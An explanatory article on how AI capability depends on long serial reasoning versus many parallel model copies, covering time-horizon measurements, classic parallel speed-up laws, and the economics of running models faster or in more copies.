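# Measuring AI capability: long serial reasoning versus many parallel copies

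## What is the difference between thinking longer and running more copies?

An AI system can use the same amount of computation to follow one line of work for a long time, with each step building on the last, or to run many copies of the same model side by side. The choice affects how well the system does on a task and how soon it finishes, so it also affects measurements of the system's capability. For example, the same model can score very differently on a test that gives it one short try and a test that gives it fifty long ones. Some forecasts about AI depend on how long a chain of reasoning one system can sustain, and others depend on how much work a very large number of copies can do in a day. Computer scientists have studied a version of this question for more than fifty years, asking how much faster a calculation gets when many processors share it.

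### How a model works through a task

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a comma. The model computes each new token from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured how much reasoning fits into a single round of this loop by the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, in which each operation needs the result of the one before it. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that chain is at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations long, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore raises this limit by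 only 20 operations. The network handles all the tokens in parallel, so a longer text adds many operations but hardly lengthens the chain.

For a language model, thinking longer mostly means writing more tokens in one sequence. The model can only reason so far in one pass through its network. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in the next pass. Researchers call this written reasoning the chain of thought. A model that has written 5,000 tokens of it has gone through its network 5,000 times, and the last pass can depend on every earlier one.

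When a task requires more than writing an answer, developers connect the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The model writes a command, a program executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model continues. An agent run is the whole loop, from the instructions to the final answer.

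Commands and their results accumulate quickly, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Its recall also gets less accurate as the window fills. One way to work around this limit is compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude summarizes the older part of a conversation and continues from the summary, while the latest turns can be kept word for word. Agents also keep notes in files. A Claude agent that played Pokémon kept a tally of its training over more than a thousand game steps, and it read its notes after each reset to continue. These methods let a run go on for many hours, far past the size of the window. But its continuity depends on the summaries, and Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

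A model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run many instances of it at once. Each running instance is a *copy*. The copies start out identical, but each has its own context window and cannot see what the others write unless developers give them a shared place to write.

### Work, depth and speed

Suppose a house has six rooms and a hallway, each of which takes a painter four hours. Only one painter can work in each space at a time, and the hallway has to come last because everybody carries ladders through it. The *work* is the total effort, or 28 hours. The *serial depth*, also called the span or the critical path, is the longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before. Here that chain is one room and then the hallway, or eight hours. One painter finishes in 28 hours and six finish in eight, and adding more painters would not make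 it faster.

A spray gun that covers a room in one hour raises each painter's *serial speed*, the rate at which a single worker gets through the steps. The lone painter now finishes in seven hours and the team of six in two. *Throughput* is the work that all the painters together complete per hour. Six painters have six times the throughput of one while they paint the rooms, but no advantage while five of them wait for the sixth to paint the hallway.

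The natural unit of work for a language model is the token, and serial speed is the number of tokens one copy writes per second. At 50 tokens a second, one copy takes about 56 hours to write ten million output tokens. Ten copies writing a million tokens each take 5.6 hours, but only if no copy has to wait for another's output. If two million of the ten million tokens form a chain in which each part depends on the one before, the job takes at least 11 hours, however many copies run.

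Real jobs can be much bigger than that. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the work took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and roughly six billion output tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would need 3.8 years just to write that much. The job divided well because any agent could split a statement into smaller ones for other agents to prove at the same time.

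Two months later Anthropic reproduced the proof with 1,000 agents in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time, using a third of the tokens. This is weak evidence about the effect of extra copies. The second team of agents ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (auxiliary theorems) from the first team's proof, but it had no researcher to direct it and no purpose-built platform for coordination. Throughput rose only about threefold, from roughly 6,000 tokens a second to roughly 19,000, although the number of agents went from dozens to a thousand. Each agent wrote about 19 tokens a second on average. Agents write nothing while they wait for Lean to check a file or for another agent to finish a lemma, and some probably had little to do.

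### The depth of a task and the depth of a model

Serial depth is a property of a task. The house has a serial depth of eight hours whoever paints it with a brush, and nobody can shorten the chain without finding another way to do the job, such as passing the ladders through the windows. *Serial reasoning depth* is the length of the chain of dependent steps that a model can carry through reliably in one line of work. Serial speed depends on both the model and the hardware that runs it. People often confuse these when they talk about an AI that "thinks for longer". If an agent worked on its own for thirty hours, the reason may as easily be a slow server as a model that can reason reliably through a long chain of steps.

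A model's speed is separate from its reasoning depth. If a task takes 1,000 steps in a row and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed in 37% of its runs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about once in 23,000 runs. Running either model ten times faster would make its runs finish sooner but would not change its success rate.

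Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, which seems to explain a good part of their progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted samples of failed runs by cause. For a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 of 31 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The samples are small, and the o1 failures came from harder tasks, but Kwa and colleagues also list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons newer models can complete longer tasks.

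### Attempts and teams

"Running more copies" can mean two different things. One is *independent attempts*, in which each copy tries the whole task without communicating with the others, and a person or program then picks one answer. If the task were painting a house, ten painters would each paint an entire house and the owner would keep the best one. This would be wasteful for houses, but it makes sense for a mathematics problem whose answer is easy to check. Independent attempts don't shorten the chain of steps, but they raise the chance that at least one copy completes it. Researchers call this probability *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success.

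A model that fails a task once will often fail it again. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Extra attempts could only have helped with the rest. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, which is easy if a computer can check the result and can be very hard if it cannot.

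An *agent team* divides the task, and its members communicate and combine their results, as the Fermat agents did. A team can finish sooner than one copy and handle more material than fits in one context window, but it loses some information at every handover. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens to explore a question and then return a summary of one or two thousand tokens to the lead agent. Coordination can also fail outright. According to Martin, early attempts in the first Fermat project broke down because the agents lost track of the project's state, and the researchers solved this by moving them to a platform that recorded which pieces still needed a proof.

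### Time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR. Kwa and colleagues took 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one second to about 30 hours of human work. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, had each AI model attempt every task about eight times, and fitted a curve for the model's chance of success:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

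Here t is the time the task takes a human, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% *time horizon*, the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. By January 2026, the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

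METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that AI can replace at a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not two hours of the model's time, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A proper long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

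The definition specifies the human's time and the model's success rate, but not the *token budget*, which is the most text a test lets a model read and write in total on a task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when testers raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The definition also doesn't specify whether the model spends that budget in one long run, in ten separate attempts of which the best one counts, or as a team of ten copies.

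### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms that a greater-than-human intelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves as it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Speed and collective superintelligence correspond closely to serial speed and the number of copies. Quality has no exact counterpart, though serial reasoning depth covers part of it. Bostrom thought that the forms would initially be good at different tasks, and that each could eventually create the others.

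*Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, argues that speed is better than numbers. A collective needs a task that can be split into parts, has more communication overhead, and cannot finish any single part as fast as a comparable fast mind. For example, someone ten times faster can look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would. Grace concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything. Groups do bring more varied knowledge, but she gives this little weight because one fast system could try varied approaches in turn.

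For language models, it is less certain that one copy running ten times as fast can match ten parallel copies. A single copy that tries ten approaches in turn has to fit all of them, or summaries of them, into one context window, while ten copies each have their own. The comparison also assumes that a copy ten times as fast is available, but a developer may find it much easier to start nine more copies.

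### Reading a score or a forecast

A benchmark table usually has one score for each model. Suppose one model scores 60% in a single run with a limit of a million tokens, and another scores 65% with the best of eight runs, each with a limit of ten million tokens. The second model may have used eighty times as much computation, so readers can't tell from the scores alone which model is more capable.

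In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Even if that date is right, the speed of research afterwards would also depend on how many copies of the model a laboratory ran, which might be a hundred or a million, and on whether its experiments could run separately or each depended on the result of the last. METR points out that most projects that take people months involve collaboration, while the tasks in its test suite are all self-contained. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a horizon of several months could replace one person working alone for that long or a group that shares the work.

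## How much faster does a task get when workers are added?

One painter needed 28 hours to paint the house and six painters needed eight, so six times the labor made the job 3.5 times faster. That ratio, the time one worker takes divided by the time N workers take, is the *speed-up*. Computer scientists have several formulas for it, which can give very different answers. For a hundred workers and a job that is 5% serial, one well-known formula gives 17 and another gives 95, mostly because they hold different things fixed.

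### The same job, sooner

Gene Amdahl, then a computer designer at IBM, argued against building computers out of many cooperating processors (Amdahl, 1967). He observed that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads went on managing data, which he called "housekeeping", and that this share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve it, but Amdahl thought cutting it to a third was highly improbable. A fifth to a seventh of the original running time would therefore remain no matter how many processors handled the rest, so the computer would run at most five to seven times faster.

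The paper has no equations, but the argument turns into one easily. Let a job take one worker one unit of time. A share p of that time goes on work that any number of workers can split evenly, and the remaining 1 − p goes on serial work, which only one worker at a time can do. N workers still need 1 − p for the serial part, but they get through the rest in p/N. So:

time on N workers = (1 − p) + p/N

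speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

By Amdahl's law, if 95% of a task can be split among workers (p = 0.95), ten workers finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it 16.8 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 however many workers are added, because the serial 5% still takes a twentieth of the original time. With a hundred workers, that serial part takes up 84% of the run, and 99 of the workers are idle during it.

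Adding workers speeds up only the parallel part of a job, while making each worker faster speeds up the serial part too. Going from 100 workers to 200 raises the speed-up from 16.8 to 18.3, but doubling the speed of the original 100 raises it to 33.6. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

### A bigger job in the same time

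In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could design a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel computer than on a single processor. Denning (1988) pointed out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that a limit of 200 is equivalent to assuming that at least half a percent of any practical program is serial.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016, 1,020 and 1,021 for three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The serial parts took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. For those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200.

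Gustafson argued that hardly anyone buys a bigger computer to run the same problem. People use the extra processors to run a finer simulation, sized to finish in about the time they are willing to wait, so the job grows while the running time stays fixed. Loading the program and reading the input take about as long as before, so nearly all the growth is in the part that the processors can share.

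To derive the formula, let the run on N workers take one unit of time, and let s′ be the share of it that goes on serial work. During the rest, 1 − s′, all N workers are busy. A lone worker would have to do their N portions one after another, which would take (1 − s′)N. Therefore:

scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

Gustafson credits this to his Sandia colleague E. Barsis, though it became known as Gustafson's law. With s′ = 0.05, a hundred workers do about 95 times as much work as one could in the same time, and this ratio has no upper limit as workers are added.

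The two laws look like rivals, but Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that they are one formula with two definitions of the serial share. Amdahl's share is a fraction of the time that one worker would take. Gustafson's is a fraction of the time that N workers take, which is much shorter, so the same serial work makes up a much bigger part of it. To convert Gustafson's share s′ into Amdahl's share s:

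s = s′ / (s′ + (1 − s′)N)

In the example with a hundred workers, serial work takes up 5% of the parallel run but only 0.053% of the one-worker run, and Amdahl's formula with 0.053% also gives a speed-up of 95. Shi's example has ten workers and a parallel run that is 60% serial, so Gustafson's formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. If that run takes 10 units of time, one worker would need 46, six of them serial, and Amdahl's formula with a share of 6/46 also gives 4.6. Measured against the one-worker run, the serial shares at Sandia are only 0.0004% to 0.0008%, which is why those programs came so close to a perfect speed-up.

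When someone needs a particular theorem proved as soon as possible, the job has a fixed size, and its serial share limits how much extra workers can help. A laboratory that wants to prove as many theorems as possible by Friday can give each new worker a different one. The figure of 95 applies to the laboratory's case and can't be used to predict how soon the single theorem will be proved.

Gustafson's result also depends on the serial part staying the same size as the job grows. *Speedup and efficiency of computational parallelization* (Schryen, 2022) gives a general model in which each part can grow at its own rate. If the serial part grows as fast as the parallel part, the speedup is again limited to 20, however big the job gets. If the serial part stays fixed and the parallel part grows only with the square root of the number of workers, a hundred workers give a speedup of about 66. Making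 a simulation finer hardly increases its loading time, but a more ambitious research project may well need more rounds of experiments, each planned from the results of the last.

### Work and span

Amdahl's law overestimates how much faster the house can be painted by adding painters. The hallway is the serial part and takes four of the 28 hours, so the formula gives a maximum speedup of 28/4 = 7. The actual maximum is 3.5, because two painters cannot share a room. The formula assumes that workers can divide everything outside the serial part indefinitely.

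The possible speed-up depends on a task's work (its total number of steps) and its span (the longest chain of dependent steps). Charles Leiserson's *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* gives two limits. P workers need at least work/P time, since each does at most one step at a time, and they need at least as much time as the span. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore work divided by span, which for the house is 28/8 = 3.5.

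Both limits give the least time a job could take. Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a limit in the other direction, for steps that each take one unit of time:

time on P workers ≤ (work − span)/P + span

To prove the bound, we sort the steps into rows, placing each step one row below the latest step it has to wait for. The number of rows equals the span. The workers clear one row at a time, and a row with r steps takes them r/P rounds, rounded up. Rounding up adds at most 1 − 1/P rounds to each row, so the total is at most work/P + span × (1 − 1/P) rounds.

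Leiserson's example is a graph of 18 steps whose longest chain has nine. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (Gunther, 2011) sorts the steps into rows of 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Two workers need one round for each row of one or two steps and two rounds for each row of three or four, for a total of 12 rounds.

| Workers | Least possible time (larger of work/P and span) | Time clearing row by row | Brent's upper bound | Speed-up, row by row |
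|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 11.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 10.8 | 2 |

A fifth worker adds nothing, because no row has more than four steps. Five of the 18 steps have a row to themselves, so Amdahl's law would put the maximum speedup at 3.6. (Gunther counts four serial steps and gets 4.5.) Both figures are much too high, because the other rows also have to be done one after another.

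The ten-million-token job in the previous section takes at least 11.1 hours because the steps in its chain must be done in order. By Brent's bound, ten copies would finish it in at most 15.6 hours if they always find the next available piece and lose no time to coordination. Going from ten copies to a hundred could therefore save at most about four and a half hours.

The span depends on the method as well as the task. In a formula such as a + x(b + x(c + …)), the innermost bracket has to be calculated first. With 1,024 separate numbers, the formula takes 1,023 operations in a row, so extra processors don't help. Brent proved that algebra can rearrange any such formula so that P processors need at most 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/P steps, where n is the count of numbers. For this formula, that is at most 142 steps with a hundred processors and 40 with unlimited processors. However, the rearranged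 formula can require up to ten times as many operations. With ten processors the limit is 1,063 steps, slightly more than one processor needs for the original formula. Computer scientists believe that some problems have no shortcut like this, but nobody has looked for one for most everyday tasks.

### When extra workers slow the job down

Adding a worker can delay a job even if the workers spend no time communicating. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied workers who share a priority list. When a worker becomes free, they take the first task on the list that is ready to start.

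Suppose the list has nine tasks. Task 1 takes three hours and must finish before task 9, which takes nine hours. Tasks 2, 3 and 4 take two hours each, and task 4 must finish before tasks 5 to 8, which take four hours each. With three workers, tasks 5 to 8 are not ready when task 1 finishes at hour three, so the worker who finished it starts task 9. All the tasks are done at hour 12. With four workers, task 4 starts immediately and finishes at hour two. When task 1 finishes at hour three, task 8 is ready and higher on the list than task 9, so the free worker takes task 8. Task 9 has to wait until hour six, and the job ends at hour 15.

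Graham proved that going from n workers to n′ can multiply the finishing time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′, or 1.5 in this case. Reordering the list can always prevent the delay, but this requires knowing the task lengths in advance.

Communication causes a more persistent kind of slowdown. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, first wrote down what became known as the universal scalability law in 1993. If α stands for the serial share 1 − p, Amdahl's law becomes N / (1 + α(N − 1)). Gunther added one more term:

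speed-up = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

In Gunther's *How to Quantify Scalability*, α measures *contention*, the time workers spend queueing for something they have to share, and β measures *coherency*, the time they spend bringing one another's information up to date. If every worker has to exchange updates with every other, N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the work of updating grows roughly with the square of N. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) lists online reservation systems and database record updates among the cases where both kinds of delay occur.

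To find the peak, write the law as the time the job takes, as a share of the time one worker needs:

time on N workers = (1 − α)/N + α + β(N − 1)

As workers are added, the left term shrinks, the middle term stays the same, and the communication term grows by β per worker. The total time is smallest at N = √((1 − α)/β), and beyond that each new worker adds more time than they save. The table uses a 5% serial share for all three laws, measured on the parallel run for Gustafson's law. It sets β to 0.0001, so each extra worker adds 0.01% of the original job's time in communication.

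| Workers | Amdahl's law (same job) | Universal scalability law (same job, with communication) | Gustafson's law (the job grows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 950 |

Speedup peaks at 97 workers, and a thousand workers would finish slightly later than ten. Gunther compares the communication term to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

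Analysts usually estimate α and β by fitting the curve to measurements, and Gunther recommends using at least six. They can tell from the fitted values whether queueing or communication is the problem, but not what to fix. β depends on how people organize the work. A thousand agents that all have to keep up with one another form 499,500 pairs. If they all report to a coordinator, or write to one shared record as the Fermat agents did, there are only about a thousand links. However, agents can end up queueing for the coordinator, which raises α.

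### Where AI work departs from the laws

All of these formulas apply only to jobs whose steps someone could in principle count beforehand. That is realistic for an ordinary program. According to the documentation of OpenCilk, a system for writing parallel programs, a program's dependency graph does not change with the number of processors, so a programmer can find it by running the program once on a single processor.

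An AI agent may take a different path each time it attempts a task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' predictions of their own token use were usually too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the true figures. With this much variation between runs, timing one agent once and a team once gives little evidence about the speed-up.

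Variation in running time also slows a team directly, because the team must wait for its slowest member. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that the cost of runs typically varies by a factor of about 1.34, meaning that roughly two thirds of runs cost within that factor of the median. If running times vary as much as costs do, and ten copies take equal shares of a job, the slowest will take about 1.6 times as long as a typical copy. With a hundred copies, the slowest will take about twice as long.

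Adding copies can also change the total work, which breaks Shi's condition that the serial and parallel runs take the same number of steps. Suppose a problem has two approaches, one that fails after ten hours and one that succeeds after one hour. A copy that starts with the wrong approach takes 11 hours. Two copies that try one each finish in an hour, so doubling the workers seems to make the job 11 times faster. Shi's remedy is to compare the parallel run with the best serial method. A single copy that switched between the approaches every hour would finish in two hours, so the speed-up is two.

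Errors matter even more, and these formulas assume that workers never make any. If a hundred copies each do one piece of a job and each piece is 95% likely to be right, the chance that every piece is right is 0.6%. Without a check, the copies finish quickly but the result almost certainly contains an error. With a reliable check, the failed pieces can be retried, which raises the chance of a complete result to 78% after two rounds and 99% after three. This adds a little work and makes the chain of sequential steps slightly longer. The 78% and 99% figures assume that a second try is independent of the first, which is too optimistic for models that tend to fail the same task repeatedly.

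Finally, the formulas assume that the job is already divided into pieces, but dividing it is often serial work. If an agent has to read a codebase for an hour before it can hand out parts of a 20-hour job, that hour alone limits the speed-up to 20. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that Amdahl's law set an upper limit on the speed-up for teams of up to five agents, on coding tasks whose dependencies the researchers had specified in advance. The median speed-up over a single agent was 1.36 when the researchers also assigned the pieces, but 0.88, a slowdown, when the agents had to share them out themselves.

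## Can the same chips run either faster or in more copies?

The speed-up formulas take the speed of one worker as given, but the company running a language model can choose its speed. The same chips can generate text at a moderate pace for hundreds of users or several times faster for a few, though they produce less text in total at the faster speed. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell faster modes at a higher price, which gives a rough idea of how much total output is lost by running faster.

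### Sharing a chip

mlechner, in *The Economics of LLM Inference*, compares the chip to a painter with eight apartments to do. One at a time, they take three hours each, or 24 hours in all, and she spends much of that waiting for paint to dry. If she starts the next apartment while a coat dries, she finishes all eight in about 14 hours, but the first tenant waits three or four times as long.

A chip mostly waits for its memory. To produce a token, it reads all of the model's parameters (the numbers in the model's file) and does about two operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, gives the time per token on one chip as the longer of two times:

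time per token = max(M/B, 2Nb/C)

M is the model's size in bytes, B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, N is the number of parameters, and C is the number of operations the chip does per second. The batch size, b, is the number of streams of text the chip works on together. It appears only in the second term because the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for every stream.

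For example, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, takes up 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip needs 4.8 milliseconds to read it from memory and only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. A single user gets 206 tokens a second, while the chip's arithmetic units sit idle 99.7% of the time. With a batch of 303 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each user still gets 206 tokens a second, and the chip produces 62,500 in total. Doubling the batch would halve each user's speed without raising the total.

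Up to that point, adding copies doesn't slow any of them down. Speed and number of copies start to trade off when a company wants to run the model faster than one chip can read its weights from memory.

### Splitting a model across chips

If several chips each hold part of the model, each has less to read. But they have to combine their partial results after every large matrix multiplication, and each layer has about four of these. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its chips do this about 320 times per token.

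If this language model fitted in the memory of one H100, the chip would take 42 milliseconds per token to read it and would write 24 tokens a second. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, speed peaks at 26 chips. Reading then takes 1.6 milliseconds and combining results takes 2.6, which gives 234 tokens a second, or about ten times the speed for 26 times the chips. A hundred chips would manage only about 160 tokens a second because they would spend nearly all their time communicating. Gunther's universal scalability law has the same rise and fall.

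Bigger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that achievable speed falls with the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed.

The simplified version assumes that the links between chips can carry any amount of data. In reality their capacity is limited, and the partial results they carry grow with the batch. A company that wants very high speed therefore has to shrink the batch, so fewer users share each read of the parameters. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese language model, can serve 247 users at a time on 54 chips, writing 116 tokens a second for each of them at $1.10 per million tokens. Its highest speed is 215 tokens a second, for a single user on 14 chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, that comes to about $36 per million tokens, or 33 times the cost for less than twice the speed.

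Umans' *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* gives more recent figures, from a public benchmark called InferenceX, for the open model Kimi K3 on Nvidia's B300 chips. Tokens cost about six cents per million when the chips are set up for maximum total throughput, and about 40 cents when each user gets 200 tokens a second. At the benchmark's price of $3 per chip-hour, that works out to about 13,900 tokens a second per chip in the first case and 2,100 in the second, counting both the tokens the chip reads and those it writes.

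### The cost of a long context

A model also keeps a working memory, called the KV cache, that stores intermediate results for every earlier token. The chips read all of it for each new token. Every stream has its own cache, so a bigger batch does not reduce the amount of cache data read per token.

Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, uses about 360 kilobytes of cache per token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips read 36 gigabytes for every token they write. Erdil estimates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and serving users more slowly does not reduce that cost.

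This makes one long run more expensive than several short ones. By the same arithmetic, cache reading costs about 30 cents for a copy that writes 100,000 tokens in a single context. It costs about three cents in total for ten copies that write 10,000 tokens each, because their caches are on average a tenth as long. DeepSeek-V3's cache is about a sixth the size, which lowers both figures but leaves their ratio the same.

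### Speculative decoding

When a batch is small, the chips have spare arithmetic capacity, which *speculative decoding* uses to write faster. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks all of them in a single pass, which takes about as long as writing one token because its network processes tokens in parallel. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own choice. The small model then continues drafting from there.

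The rule for rejecting tokens ensures that each token appears with exactly the probability the large model gives it. Suppose only two words could come next. The small model gives each a 50% chance, while the large model gives the first word 40% and the second 60%. When the small model drafts the second word, the large model always keeps it. When the small model drafts the first word, the large model keeps it 80% of the time (40% divided by 50%) and otherwise replaces it with the second. The first word therefore appears 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time and the second 60%, matching the large model's probabilities.

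The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a draft token. Erdil found rates between 70% and 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, with five tokens per draft, each round yields 3.4 tokens on average. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, a round lasts 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass, so text is generated 2.2 times as fast. A 5,000-token chain of thought takes the large model about 1,500 passes instead of 5,000.

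In Erdil's full model, speculative decoding speeds up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raises the cost per token by only 12%. It adds some work, since the draft model and the main model both process every token and some tokens are rejected, but it is a much cheaper way to double the speed than shrinking the batch.

### What faster modes cost

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026, *Claude*). The premium has since fallen. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, fast mode for the company's current top model costs twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode* gives the same maximum speed-up, and the company's price list, *Flagship models*, shows the same doubling in price for GPT-6.2 Astra.

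OpenAI also sells a mode called Ultrafast. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that this mode writes up to eight times as fast as the standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Ultrafast costs $300 per million output tokens, compared with $50 at standard speed.

An eightfold speed-up is three doublings, so each doubling multiplies the price by the cube root of six, or about 1.8. The same calculation for the other modes gives:

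| Mode | Speed, relative to standard | Price, relative to standard | Price multiplier per doubling of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast (February 2026) | 2.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast | up to 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra fast | up to 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 8 | 6 | 1.8 |

Doubling the speed probably costs the customer somewhat more than that, since the current speeds are maximums. The faster modes also charge more for the tokens a model reads, although Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the gain is mainly in how fast the model writes.

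Prices are also an imperfect guide to what the speed costs the companies. Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March 1, but the chips are unlikely to become half as efficient on that date.

### Steinhardt's estimate

In *What will GPT-2030 look like* (June 2023), Jacob Steinhardt estimated how many copies of a future model a company could run, and how fast. He reasoned that a company could run a model on the same chips it had used for training. He put human thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second, and predicted that a leading model in 2030 would write five times as fast. He estimated that the computation used to train it would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could finish that work in 2.4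 months.

He also gave a rule that a company can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. The rule comes from the geometry of matrix multiplication. If a company splits each multiplication across eight times as many chips, with twice as many along each of its three dimensions, the chips together move only twice as much data, so each chip moves a quarter as much. If data movement limits the speed, the model then runs four times as fast but uses twice as much chip time per token. With k = 5, the model would run 25 times as fast, or 125 times human speed.

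Steinhardt added that 360,000 copies could then each do a year's work in three days. By his own rule, running them at that speed would take 25 times as many chips as the original 1.8 million copies, and the original chips could run 14,400 copies at that speed.

Erdil's analysis explains why companies have not followed the rule to very high speeds. The rule leaves out the delay each time chips exchange results, which grows with the number of chips. If the rule held, each doubling of speed would multiply the price by 1.4, so an eightfold speed-up would cost 2.8 times as much, less than half of OpenAI's price for that speed-up.

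Speeds have nevertheless already reached Steinhardt's forecast for 2030. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 (2026) at 52.8 tokens a second at standard speed, about six times his figure for human thought. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 89 times human speed, though on special-purpose chips from Cerebras.

The number of copies he imagined also looks attainable. In Erdil's 54-chip setup, each H100 generates about 530 tokens a second when running DeepSeek-V3, so 1.8 million copies at five times human speed would need roughly 140,000 of these chips. Larger models or agents with long contexts would need more.

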